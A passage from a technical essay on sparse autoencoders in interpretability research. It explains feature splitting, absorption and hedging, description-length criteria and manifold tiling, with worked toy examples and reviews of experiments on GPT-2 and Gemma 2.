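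Consider two latents, *i* and *j*. We could lower *i* slightly whenever *j* is active, in proportion to *j*'s activation, and tilt *j*'s direction so that it supplies what *i* no longer does. The reconstruction stays the same. The penalty on *i* falls in proportion to *j*'s average activation, but *j* has to work a little harder if the two directions are similar. The net saving is proportional to

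$$(1 - \cos(d_i, d_j)) \cdot \text{mean}(f_j)$$

where the first factor is 0 if the directions are the same and 1 if they are at right angles.

This change runs into trouble on inputs where *j* is active and *i* is off, because activations cannot go below zero. The only remedy is to raise *i* on every input, letting the constant *b* cancel the shift, and the penalty then rises in proportion to the largest value that *j* takes while *i* is off. The pair is therefore stable against this change only if

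$$(1 - \cos(d_i, d_j)) \cdot \text{mean}(f_j) \;\le\; \max_{x:\, f_i(x)=0} f_j(x)$$

Dorrell's full condition covers all the other latents at once. Divide each latent's activation by its own average, and plot every input on which *i* is off as a point with one coordinate per latent. The convex hull of these points is the region containing all their weighted averages. At an optimum, the cosines between *i* and the other latents must correspond to a point in that region:

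$$\big(1 - \cos(d_i, d_j)\big)_j \;\in\; \text{conv}\left\{ \left(\frac{f_j(x)}{\text{mean}(f_j)}\right)_j : f_i(x) = 0 \right\}$$

Dorrell writes this with −cos on the left and subtracts 1 from each coordinate on the right, which is equivalent.

Let *i* be a dog latent and *j* a labrador latent that is always off when the dog latent is off. The region then shrinks to a single point at zero, and the condition requires 1 − cos to be zero, so the two latents must point in the same direction and be the same latent. At any other angle, some small change lowers the loss. A flat dictionary, which treats all its latents alike, therefore cannot be optimal if it contains both a general latent and a strictly narrower one.

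Splitting avoids the problem by replacing the dog latent with latents for labradors, poodles and so on, no two of which are active together. Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive latents pass the test if their directions are at right angles and some inputs activate none of them. Feature absorption, in which the dog latent doesn't activate on labradors, also avoids the problem, and he describes it as splitting with a catch-all category for the remaining dogs. Dictionaries too small for a labrador latent have a problem too, because a related condition on the reconstruction error means the dog latent must include part of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are at right angles in the network.

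Splitting is therefore weak evidence of how the network organises its features. A network could represent "dog" and "labrador" as separate features, one above the other, and the SAE would still split them. Shi and colleagues note that the loss can also favour split latents when the features behind the data have no hierarchy. They looked for evidence that split latents reported in GPT-2 Small have separate causal roles, but found no study establishing this.

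### The test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with web text. He ran it on about 65,000 tokens of similar text and compared every ordered pair among the 3,700 latents that were active on more than 0.5% of them. None of the 14 million pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again without a violation.

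Violations did appear when he used the SAE on activations unlike those it was trained on. He found 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, and none at layers 7 and 9. English Wikipedia produced none, while French and German Wikipedia and computer code produced some. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as the title of a French newspaper. On French Wikipedia it is active so often that a latent for "as" and "like" is never active without it. In the original web text, the "as/like" latent almost always activates without the foreign-word latent, so the hierarchy comes from the change of data.

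The test shows that the condition can fail, which makes the clean result on the training data more informative. But a pair can pass easily. Suppose a labrador latent is active with strength 1 on one input in a thousand, and its direction is at right angles to the dog latent's. The left side of the inequality is then 0.001. If the dog latent is off on even one of those inputs, the right side is 1 and the pair passes by a wide margin. Many near-hierarchies can therefore pass the pairwise test.

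The cut-off also matters, because 3,700 latents are only about 15% of the dictionary, and the narrowest latents produced by splitting are probably among the rare ones left out. For larger groups of latents, Dorrell tested only 25 latents, each against up to 100 others. His conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them all without being the best one. He derived them for vanilla dictionary learning, whereas real SAEs have an encoder that limits which inputs a latent can respond to.

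### What happens when there are latents to spare

Dorrell's condition concerns latents that are already in use. It would leave the blue and square latents unchanged, since each shape appears in full strength when blue is absent. Adding new latents is what breaks up independent features. If an input activates two latents, a new latent pointing in that input's direction can replace both with less total activation, because a straight line is shorter than a path with a corner.

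Repeating this for every input leads to a dictionary with one latent per input. But inputs that lie in the same direction from the constant *b* differ only in strength, so they can share a latent. Dorrell calls such a direction a ray, and the number of rays determines how many latents the best possible dictionary needs. When he trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm. Data that vary along a single line need at most two latents.

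He also derives a test for whether another latent would help. Suppose the current dictionary leaves an error of length *r* on some input, and a new latent supplies a small amount *a* of what is missing. The squared error falls by about 2*ar*. Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ per unit of activation, so the penalty rises by 2λ*a*. The new latent is worth having if *r* is greater than λ, and splitting stops only when no input has an error longer than that:

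$$\max_x \|x - \hat{x}\| \le \lambda$$

For the coloured shapes, leaving *b* aside, the penalty shrinks every active latent by λ. In the dictionary of six, a blue square is therefore short by λ in both the blue and square directions, an error of about 1.41λ. That exceeds λ, so by this test a blue-square latent lowers the loss. With nine combined latents the error is exactly λ, and splitting stops, provided that blue and square always occur in the same proportions. If the proportions vary, there are more rays and more splitting.

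Activations from a language model rarely lie on shared rays, so there may be almost as many rays as distinct inputs. Dorrell estimates that λ is typically about 2.3 for the GPT-2 SAE he tested. The SAE's error has a standard deviation of about 3 along its largest direction, so some inputs must have errors above the limit set by λ. In this idealised setting, adding latents to a dictionary of 24,576 would still improve it.

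This counts against the hope, which Leask and colleagues trace to Bricken and colleagues, that a large enough SAE would find the network's "true features". Till uses the phrase loosely for directions that have a single meaning, play a causal role in the network and cannot be divided further. If dictionary size alone determined the outcome, splitting would continue past such features until the dictionary was a catalogue of inputs. Even a dictionary with exactly as many latents as the network has features could miss some of them, because a latent for a common combination of features could take the place of one for a rare feature, as in the example with features 1, 2 and 3.

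Two other results suggest that dictionary size is not the only obstacle to recovering features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Synthetic data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but it is the only setting in which researchers can count the features an SAE misses. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that BatchTopK SAEs also need the right L0. With too few active latents they mix correlated features, and with too many they find degenerate solutions that also mix features. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

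Till's remedy was to add a term to the loss that penalises latents for having similar directions. In a quick experiment reported under his post, a commenter trained an SAE with 8,192 latents this way. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 rose from about 17 to about 18. The experiment did not show that the resulting latents were closer to the network's features. The term would also push apart features that the network represents in similar directions.

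### When a split is worth its cost

Since the usual loss puts no price on extra latents, one response is to add a price and see which splits survive. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. The best SAE is then the one that needs the fewest bits to send them at a given accuracy, an idea known as minimum description length. For each active latent, the sender must state which latent it is and how strong it is. If the dictionary has *D* latents and each strength takes *B* bits, the length for one token is at most about

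$$L_0 \,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A larger dictionary tends to lower L0 but takes more bits to identify each active latent. For a published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits for each active latent's strength, the code takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006 (7 for the strength and 1,999 to identify the latent). The SAE still has the shortest code, though by a much smaller margin, and it reconstructs the activations only approximately, while the other two are exact.

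Their toy case concerns two features, A and B, that are either present or absent. An SAE can have one latent for each, both active when A and B occur together. It can also split them into three latents that are never active together: A alone, B alone, and A-and-B. Splitting always lowers L0, because inputs with both features now activate one latent. The number of bits is the sum of the entropies of the latents, where the entropy *H*(*p*) is the average number of bits needed to say whether something with probability *p* has happened:

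$$\text{separate: } H(p_A) + H(p_B)$$

$$\text{split: } H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$$

The table works through these formulas for two features that are each present in 10% of inputs.

| Inputs with both A and B | L0, separate | L0, split | Bits, separate | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| 3% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
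| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

When A and B are independent, the split lowers L0 but makes the code longer, so Ayonrinde and colleagues would count it as wasteful. Once A and B occur together often enough, adding a latent for the pair makes the code shorter. In this example, that threshold lies between 2% and 3% of inputs. This fits the intuition that a combination is worth naming if it occurs much more often than chance predicts.

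The criterion doesn't always protect independent features. If every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, all equally likely, the same sum of entropies gives 5.5 bits for six separate latents and 4.5 for nine combined ones, so it favours the combinations. Both dictionaries describe the same nine possibilities, which a suitable code could send in 3.2 bits. The sum is too high for the separate latents because it treats them as independent, although each input has only one colour and one shape. It also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which Ayonrinde and colleagues drop because their number stays fixed as the data grow. But someone trying to understand the network has to learn the dictionary, and six entries are easier to learn than nine.

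This criterion favours a hierarchy of latents, whereas the sparsity penalty never does, which is one motive for SAEs that hold several levels at once. With "animal" and "bird" latents, the sender can state whether the animal latent is active and mention birds only if it is. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this code is always shorter than one with separate latents for birds and other animals, even though its L0 is higher. The saving can be small. For example, if 10% of inputs involve animals and 3% involve birds, the hierarchical code takes 0.557 bits and the other takes 0.560.

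To try the criterion on real data, they trained BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits. Very wide ones with a low L0 learned latents that looked almost like whole digits from the data set. The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate width, whose latents looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. This is a clear example of splitting that went too far and can be detected by description length. However, MNIST is small and simple, the optimum depends on how much error the researcher allows, and finding it requires training many SAEs.

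### Latents that tile a continuum

The features discussed so far are either present or absent, or vary only in strength, but some features vary in other ways. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a cluster of GPT-2 latents formed a cycle for the days of the week. Hue would form a similar cycle, running from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, call such a feature a manifold and ask how many latents an SAE will use to represent one.

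SAEs trained on points around a circle split it into arcs, one for each latent. With 4 latents, the arcs were broad. With 8 and 24, they became narrower, and the loss kept falling slowly until the dictionary had dozens of latents. The SAEs were tiling the circle. The boundaries between the arcs depend on how many latents are available, so nothing in the circle itself marks where one latent stops and the next begins.

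A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and those spent on tiling are not available for anything else. Michaud and colleagues model the choice as an allocation problem. If feature *i* occurs with probability *p*ᵢ and the SAE gives it *n*ᵢ latents, training should minimise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on that feature and *N* is the size of the dictionary. A feature that is just present or absent needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features were like that, a dictionary of *N* latents would learn the *N* most frequent ones, and a larger dictionary would simply go further down the list.

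The calculation changes when a manifold is near the top of the list. Suppose the manifold occurs in 10% of inputs, and another latent would lower the loss on those inputs by 0.001. Suppose also that a feature the SAE lacks occurs in one input out of 100,000, and a latent for it would lower the loss on those inputs by nearly 1. Averaged over all inputs, the gain is 0.0001 from refining the manifold and about 0.00001 from adding the new feature, so the latent goes to the manifold.

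To see where this leads, Michaud and colleagues assume that feature frequencies and losses both follow power laws, with *p*ᵢ proportional to *i*^−(1+α) and *L* proportional to *n*^−β. A large α means that frequencies drop off quickly down the list, and a small β means that tiling keeps paying off slowly for a long time. The number of features that a dictionary of size *N* discovers is then

$$D(N) \propto N \ \text{ if } \alpha < \beta, \qquad D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} \ \text{ if } \beta < \alpha$$

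If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation with β much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered about 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to a single very common manifold.

It is unclear whether real SAEs are in this regime. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the latents of SAEs for Gemma 2 are active, but the slopes they measured (−0.57 and −0.74) correspond to −(1 + α) in their formula, which would make α negative. An indirect estimate from how language models improve with size gives 0.07 to 0.34. They found a β of about 0.05 in SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which is low enough for the bad regime under either positive estimate of α.

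The spheres were unrealistic in that every point had the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

This seems to conflict with Dorrell's result, since points spread over a disc lie on infinitely many rays, so his ideal dictionary would keep adding latents. The likely explanation is the encoder, which his theory leaves out. A strong input pointing partly in a latent's direction can give the encoder the same weighted sum as a weak input pointing exactly in that direction. A latent that activates on an input of strength 0.5 along its own direction will also activate on one of strength 2 that is as much as 75 degrees off. It therefore cannot respond only to a narrow ray, and splitting stops much sooner than the loss alone would suggest.

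Real dictionaries give some support to this more hopeful picture. If thousands of latents were tiling one manifold, many would point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found no large group of such latents in the SAEs for Gemma 2. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined closely, with about 262,000 latents, the neighbours were all dead. An SAE for an image-recognition network did have a meaningful fraction of near-identical latents, which could be tiles or plain duplicates. On this evidence, runaway tiling is a risk that researchers have not yet observed at scale in a language model, whereas a sparsity penalty pushes any flat dictionary towards combinations and away from hierarchies.

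## When does a coarse latent stop covering its own cases?

Despite the pressure against hierarchies, a flat dictionary can keep both a dog latent and a labrador latent if the dog latent stays off on labradors. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this feature absorption, because the narrower latent takes the general feature's direction into its own. Every input that activates the dog latent still involves a dog, so a researcher who reads only those inputs won't notice that the labradors are missing.

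### Two latents for dogs and labradors

Suppose a network represents "dog" by a direction *p* and "labrador" by a direction *c*, both of length one and at right angles to each other. A text about a poodle gives the activation vector *p* (ignoring whatever else distinguishes poodles), a text about a labrador gives *p* + *c*, and a text without dogs gives zero. An SAE with two latents could copy this arrangement faithfully:

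$$f_{dog} = \sigma(p \cdot x), \quad f_{lab} = \sigma(c \cdot x), \quad \hat{x} = f_{dog}\, p + f_{lab}\, c$$

Here σ sets negative values to zero. On a labrador both latents have an activation of 1, so the L1 cost is 2. An absorbing SAE changes the dog latent's encoder and the labrador latent's decoder:

$$f_{dog} = \sigma((p - c) \cdot x), \quad f_{lab} = \sigma(\sqrt{2}\, c \cdot x), \quad \hat{x} = f_{dog}\, p + f_{lab}\, \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

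On a labrador, the dog encoder now computes (*p* − *c*)·(*p* + *c*) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the dog latent is off. The labrador latent has an activation of √2, and multiplying this by its direction gives exactly *p* + *c*.

| Input | Activation vector | Faithful: dog, labrador | L1 cost | Absorbing: dog, labrador | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Poodle | *p* | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
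| Labrador | *p* + *c* | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both SAEs reconstruct all three inputs perfectly, so their losses differ only in the L1 penalty. If 10% of texts involve a dog and 2% a labrador, the average L1 penalty is 0.12 for the faithful SAE and 0.108 for the absorbing one, before multiplying by the penalty coefficient. Any positive coefficient therefore favours absorption. Designs without an L1 penalty can favour it too, because absorption represents a labrador with one active latent instead of two, and a TopK SAE can use the freed slot to reconstruct something else.

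Training can also get there gradually. Chanin and colleagues prove this with a parameter δ that runs from 0 (faithful) to 1 (fully absorbing), where the dog encoder is *p* − δ*c* and the labrador decoder is *c* + δ*p*. Reconstruction is exact for every δ. They let the labrador decoder grow longer than one, which brings the cost of a labrador down to 1 at full absorption. If we hold its length at one, as most SAEs do, the cost is

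$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls all the way from 2 to 1.41, so a small step towards absorption always pays. The proof compares only the dictionaries in this one family. As Shi and colleagues point out, it does not show that the best dictionary of all would absorb.

Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only when another did, the SAE absorbed the general feature, as in the table. A BatchTopK SAE did the same on a slightly larger data set.

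Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied from input to input, the narrower latent could no longer supply exactly the right amount of it, and the general latent supplied the rest. The general latent activated at only 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and turned off when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the narrower feature doesn't always imply the general one. In a run where the narrower feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation fell to 0.67 whenever both were present.

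Absorption affects a latent's encoder and decoder differently. The dog latent's decoder still points exactly along "dog", but its encoder has an exception for labradors. The labrador latent's encoder picks out labradors correctly, but its decoder also adds "dog".

### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a general feature whose cases they could list without relying on an SAE, so they chose the first letter of a word. Every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S, just as every labrador is a dog.

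Their prompts gave the model a few examples, such as that "tartan" has the first letter T, and then asked for the first letter of another word. The main model was Gemma 2 2B, which does this well. They recorded the activations at that word's position and trained a probe for each letter. Each probe is a simple classifier, here logistic regression, that looks for one direction separating, for example, the S-words from the rest. They trained the probes on 80% of the words and tested them on the other 20%. The probes served as the ground truth, because if a probe can find the S in the activations, the information is there and an S latent should be active.

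For each letter they then took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one or two latents stood out. They scored these latents by precision (the share of words activating the latent that have the letter), recall (the share of words with the letter that activate the latent) and F1, which combines the two. No SAE performed as well as the probes. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. The best average F1 came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second, but the best L0 differed between letters.

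A latent for words that start with S, in a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, shows how a coarse latent can lose recall. This S latent was active on most such words, with an F1 of 0.81. It was not active on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, for variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But its activation on "short" was about five times as large as the S latent's activations on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

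A similarity of 0.12 could be an accident, so Chanin and colleagues checked whether the model used it. They measured the model's preference for the correct letter, where *g* is the score (logit) that the model gives each capital letter as the next token, *y* is the correct letter and *L* is the alphabet:

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{|L| - 1} \sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

Ablating the "short" latent lowered *m* by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. Ablating only what remained of the "short" latent after removing the probe direction had no significant effect. So the model used the S component of the "short" latent to spell the word, and the S latent contributed nothing.

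Chanin and colleagues distinguish this from harmless splitting, as in a layer 0 SAE where one latent covered words with a lowercase "l" and another covered words with a capital "L". Together, the two latents covered the whole letter. To find such pairs automatically, the researchers trained probes on the best *k* latents, increasing *k* by one each time, and counted a latent as part of a split if adding it raised F1 by more than 0.03. Adding the second L latent raised F1 by about 0.08.

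They then counted absorption in four steps:

1. Find all the latents into which the letter has split.
2. Collect the words on which all of these latents are off although the probe identifies the letter correctly, taking a random 200 if there are more.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on these words, with an approximation called integrated gradients.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 to the probe.

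The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe identifies correctly:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe gets right}}$$

If the probe detects the initial S in 1,000 words, the S latents miss 300 of them, and a single other latent dominates on 150 of those 300, the absorption rate is 15%.

Chanin and colleagues applied this to the Gemma Scope SAEs, a public collection from Google DeepMind, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and added TopK SAEs for Llama. All of the hundreds of SAEs they tested had some absorption. Among the Gemma SAEs, the rate was higher in wider and sparser (lower-L0) dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report that average rates reached about 0.35. The rates differed widely between letters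 but showed no clear trend across layers.

The measure probably misses a good deal of absorption. It excludes words on which two latents share the letter, and words on which the letter latent is weakly active, as in partial absorption. It also fails beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablations at the original word have little effect. Shi and colleagues note that Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and did not estimate how often the measure gives false positives. Chanin and colleagues had already written that a wide range of thresholds should give similar results. The choice of task is a bigger limitation, because spelling is unusually easy to check and absorption rates for features such as "dog" or "deception" could be quite different.

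With absorption, a latent's label also no longer matches its place in a hierarchy. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. If the latents matched the features, the set for "short" would lie inside the set for S-words. But an absorbing latent is active on words where the letter latent is off, so its set cannot lie inside the letter latent's. Checking which latents are always active together therefore cannot recover the hierarchy.

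### When the dictionary is too small

A smaller dictionary has less absorption, but its latents for general features can still be unreliable. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it mixes part of one into the latent for the other.

The dog example needs only one change, which is to give the SAE a single latent. Suppose 20% of inputs involve a dog that isn't a labrador and 5% involve a labrador. We might expect the latent to point along *p*, since dogs are more common than labradors. Let it point instead at an angle θ from *p* towards *c*, and let its activation be the length of the input along that direction. Leaving the SAE's constants aside, the average squared error is

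$$0.20 \sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the error on other dogs, to which the tilted latent now adds a little "labrador". The second is the error on labradors. With no tilt the total is 0.05, all of it from labradors, and it falls to its minimum of 0.038 at a tilt of about 13 degrees. Squared error penalizes a few large misses more than many small ones, so adding a small error on all the other dogs can lower the total by reducing the larger error on labradors.

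At that angle the labrador component is 0.24 times as large as the dog component. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on features with these frequencies and found a ratio of about a quarter. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't remove the tilt, because tilting the latent doesn't change which inputs activate it.

They also varied how the two features were related. When the second feature could occur alone but was more common alongside the first, hedging appeared under a weak penalty and vanished under a strong one. This can happen because the tilted latent also activates when the second feature occurs alone. When the second feature was less common alongside the first, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference. When the features were independent, the latent contained only the first feature, though the constant *b* in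 the decoder picked up some of the second. An SAE with a latent for each feature recovered both when they were merely correlated, but would have shown absorption if they had been strictly nested.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Which term of the loss produces it | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| What it requires | One feature entails the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
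| Which features have latents | Both | Only one |
| What happens to the dog latent | Its encoder excludes labradors, its decoder stays clean | Both parts include some "labrador" |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | Worse | Better |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues used the fact that new latents should relieve it. If an old latent contains part of a feature, and the SAE then gains a latent for that feature, the old one should give that part up. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. A copy without the new latents had the same additional training, as a control. For each of the *L* old latents, let δᵢ be the difference between its decoder directions in the two SAEs. The hedging degree is

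$$h = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \big( \|P_{new}\, \delta_i\| - \|P_{rand}\, \delta_i\| \big)$$

where *P*ₙₑw keeps the part of the change that lies along the 64 new directions and *P*ᵣₐₙd the part that lies along 64 random ones. A value above zero means that the old latents moved along the new directions by more than chance would explain. The test looks only at decoders, because in their model of absorption a new narrow latent changes the encoder of the general latent and leaves its decoder alone.

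SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The hedging degree was far higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it fell a lot as the dictionaries grew, but it never reached zero. L0 mattered much less than width, although BatchTopK SAEs hedged somewhat more when L0 was very low. This is good evidence that existing latents lose part of what they represent when new ones are added. The lost part may not always be a wrongly mixed feature, since a latent that splits would also move relative to the new latent.

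Shi and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether this is a fault, because networks can merge correlated features themselves. If the network has one direction for "dog with a bit of labrador", an SAE latent that does the same describes it correctly, even though it disagrees with our list of features. In the toy model we know the features because we invented them. In Gemma 2 2B, a positive hedging degree means that the latents depend on how many latents the SAE has, but we'd need further evidence from the network to say which version is right.

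### Theories of which outcome wins

If absorption comes from the penalty and hedging from the reconstruction error, it should be possible to calculate which arrangement wins at a given setting. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive such a boundary for a family of concepts like fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its children. Each child's direction is a shared family direction *v* plus a part of its own, α*r*ᵢ, where all the *r*ᵢ have length one and are at right angles to *v* and to each other. A large α means that the children have little in common. An input on which *k* children are present is the sum of their directions:

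$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i$$

They compare two dictionaries under a penalty of λ for each active latent. One has a latent for every child, so it reconstructs the input exactly and pays λ*k*. The other has a single latent for the family direction. It pays λ only once but misses the children's own parts, which adds α²*k* to the squared error. The family latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

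With α² = 0.25, the boundary is 0.5 when two children are present and 0.33 when there are four, and it approaches 0.25 as the number grows. A single shared latent saves more when an input contains more children.

HiPACE uses "absorption" to mean that a family latent replaces the latents for its children. This is almost the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues found in their first-letter experiments, where the narrow latent remains and takes over the general direction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a table of three notions of absorption, and they state that their theorem does not predict the first-letter kind. The table describes that kind as a child latent failing to fire on some of its cases, but in the experiments it was the general latent that failed to fire. HiPACE treats a dictionary with a latent for every child as the opposite of absorption, yet each of those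 latents includes the family direction, just as the absorbing labrador latent includes "dog".

The boundary also gives no reason to prefer coarse latents when the children exclude each other. A patch has only one shade and a dog usually has one breed, so *k* is 1. The family latent then incurs the same penalty as a child latent and still leaves an error, so it is never the better choice unless the dictionary runs out of latents. A faithful dictionary, with a family latent plus one for each child's own part, is always worse than child latents in this model because it needs *k* + 1 active latents instead of *k*.

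In a test of the boundary across 30 artificial settings, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted penalty, but the test compared the two strategies' losses directly, without training an SAE. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, 12 of 16 settings matched the prediction to within one step in the number of active latents. The other four, all with 16 children, kept a family latent alongside latents for the children's own parts.

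For real SAEs they used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and families of nouns from the lexical database WordNet. Their preregistered test predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the estimated boundary and a measure of absorption, but the correlation was +0.41, which they traced to differences in family size. They then used 50 families to develop a new statistic, which compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match the parent and the children, and froze it before testing it on other families. Controlling for family size, it correlated with the estimated boundary at −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11, as predicted. But once family size is accounted for, the estimated boundary depends mainly on α, so the result mostly shows that families with less in common have a weaker shared direction in the dictionary, which many other accounts would also predict. Interventions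 did not separate the levels either, because adding the parent's direction shifted the model's output by the same amount as adding a child's.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that hedging cannot explain their results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they examined had a median cosine similarity of 0.94. This alignment would be stronger evidence against absorption of the first-letter kind than against hedging. In the hedging experiments of Chanin and colleagues, the component from another feature entered the encoder and decoder directions about equally, so the two stayed well aligned.

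Calculating the lowest-loss dictionary is useful only if training finds something close to it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether it does on a problem from Lionel Levine's research agenda. For two nested features, Levine proves that the best dictionary has one latent on the general feature and one on the joint direction, which is the absorbing solution for *p* and *c*. Levine then asks for a phase diagram showing at which shares of nested features, penalties and dictionary sizes trained SAEs recover the features, and at which they merge them.

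Plascencia's artificial data had 256 features packed into 64 dimensions, with an average of up to eight active at a time. To count as recovering the features, an SAE had to have a separate latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to each one. To count as merged, a latent had to be close to a blend of two features. He trained 200 SAEs by the prescribed method at 10 of the map's 165 settings, and another 3,300 across all 165 settings by a more common and much faster method. None of the 3,500 SAEs recovered the features or contained a merged latent.

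He calls the result a diffuse phase. In the 200 main runs, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the typical feature's best match among the latents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, and 10 to 28 times too many latents were active. Training for twice as long at one setting changed almost nothing. The share of nested features made little difference, but this result is hard to interpret because nesting a feature also made it rarer. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents improved recovery the most, but even then fewer than 4% of the features had a matching latent.

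Plascencia's result doesn't refute the absorption experiments, in which latents for letters and words clearly exist. Chanin and colleagues' artificial data had four features in a space with more than enough dimensions for them, whereas Plascencia's had four features for every dimension. He also used a plain L1 design, without the methods that later SAEs use to revive dead latents, and tested only one set of feature directions. Still, his result limits what we can infer from the theories, because training may settle on a dictionary that is neither faithful nor absorbing even when an absorbing one has the lowest loss. Low reconstruction error doesn't rule this out.

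### Reading a label in small and large dictionaries

Suppose a researcher finds a latent that is active on texts about dogs and labels it "dog". In a small dictionary, the label may be fairly accurate about when the latent is active, but the latent's direction probably also includes parts of other features that tend to occur with dogs and have no latent of their own. If ablating the latent changes the model's output, the change could come from removing "dog" or from removing part of one of these other features.

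In a large dictionary, a coarse latent may have a cleaner direction but miss some of its cases. A "dog" latent then fires on dogs unless a narrower latent has taken over, and no list of the exceptions exists. An active latent is still good evidence of a dog, particularly in SAEs with a low L0, where precision was high, but an inactive latent is poor evidence that there is no dog. This matters most when a latent is used as an alarm, for example for deceptive behaviour. Narrow labels are misleading in the opposite way, because they leave out part of what the latent does. A latent labelled "short" seems to represent one word, but it also supplies the word's first letter, and its similarity to the S direction is so slight that few people would notice it.

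There may be no intermediate dictionary size that avoids both absorption and hedging. In Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries of about 16,000 latents already had absorption, and hedging was still measurable at 65,536. A probe can expose either problem, but only after someone has named the feature and collected examples of it, and SAEs were attractive because they seemed to make that unnecessary.

These faults also affect the comparison between coarse and fine causes. Suppose a network pecks at any red target, as Sophie does, and the scarlet latent in a large SAE has absorbed "red". On a scarlet target the red latent is already off, so ablating it changes nothing. Ablating the scarlet latent stops the pecking, because it removes the red component too. A researcher who trusted the labels would wrongly conclude that the network responds only to scarlet, as Alice does.

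## Are fine features determinates of coarse ones?

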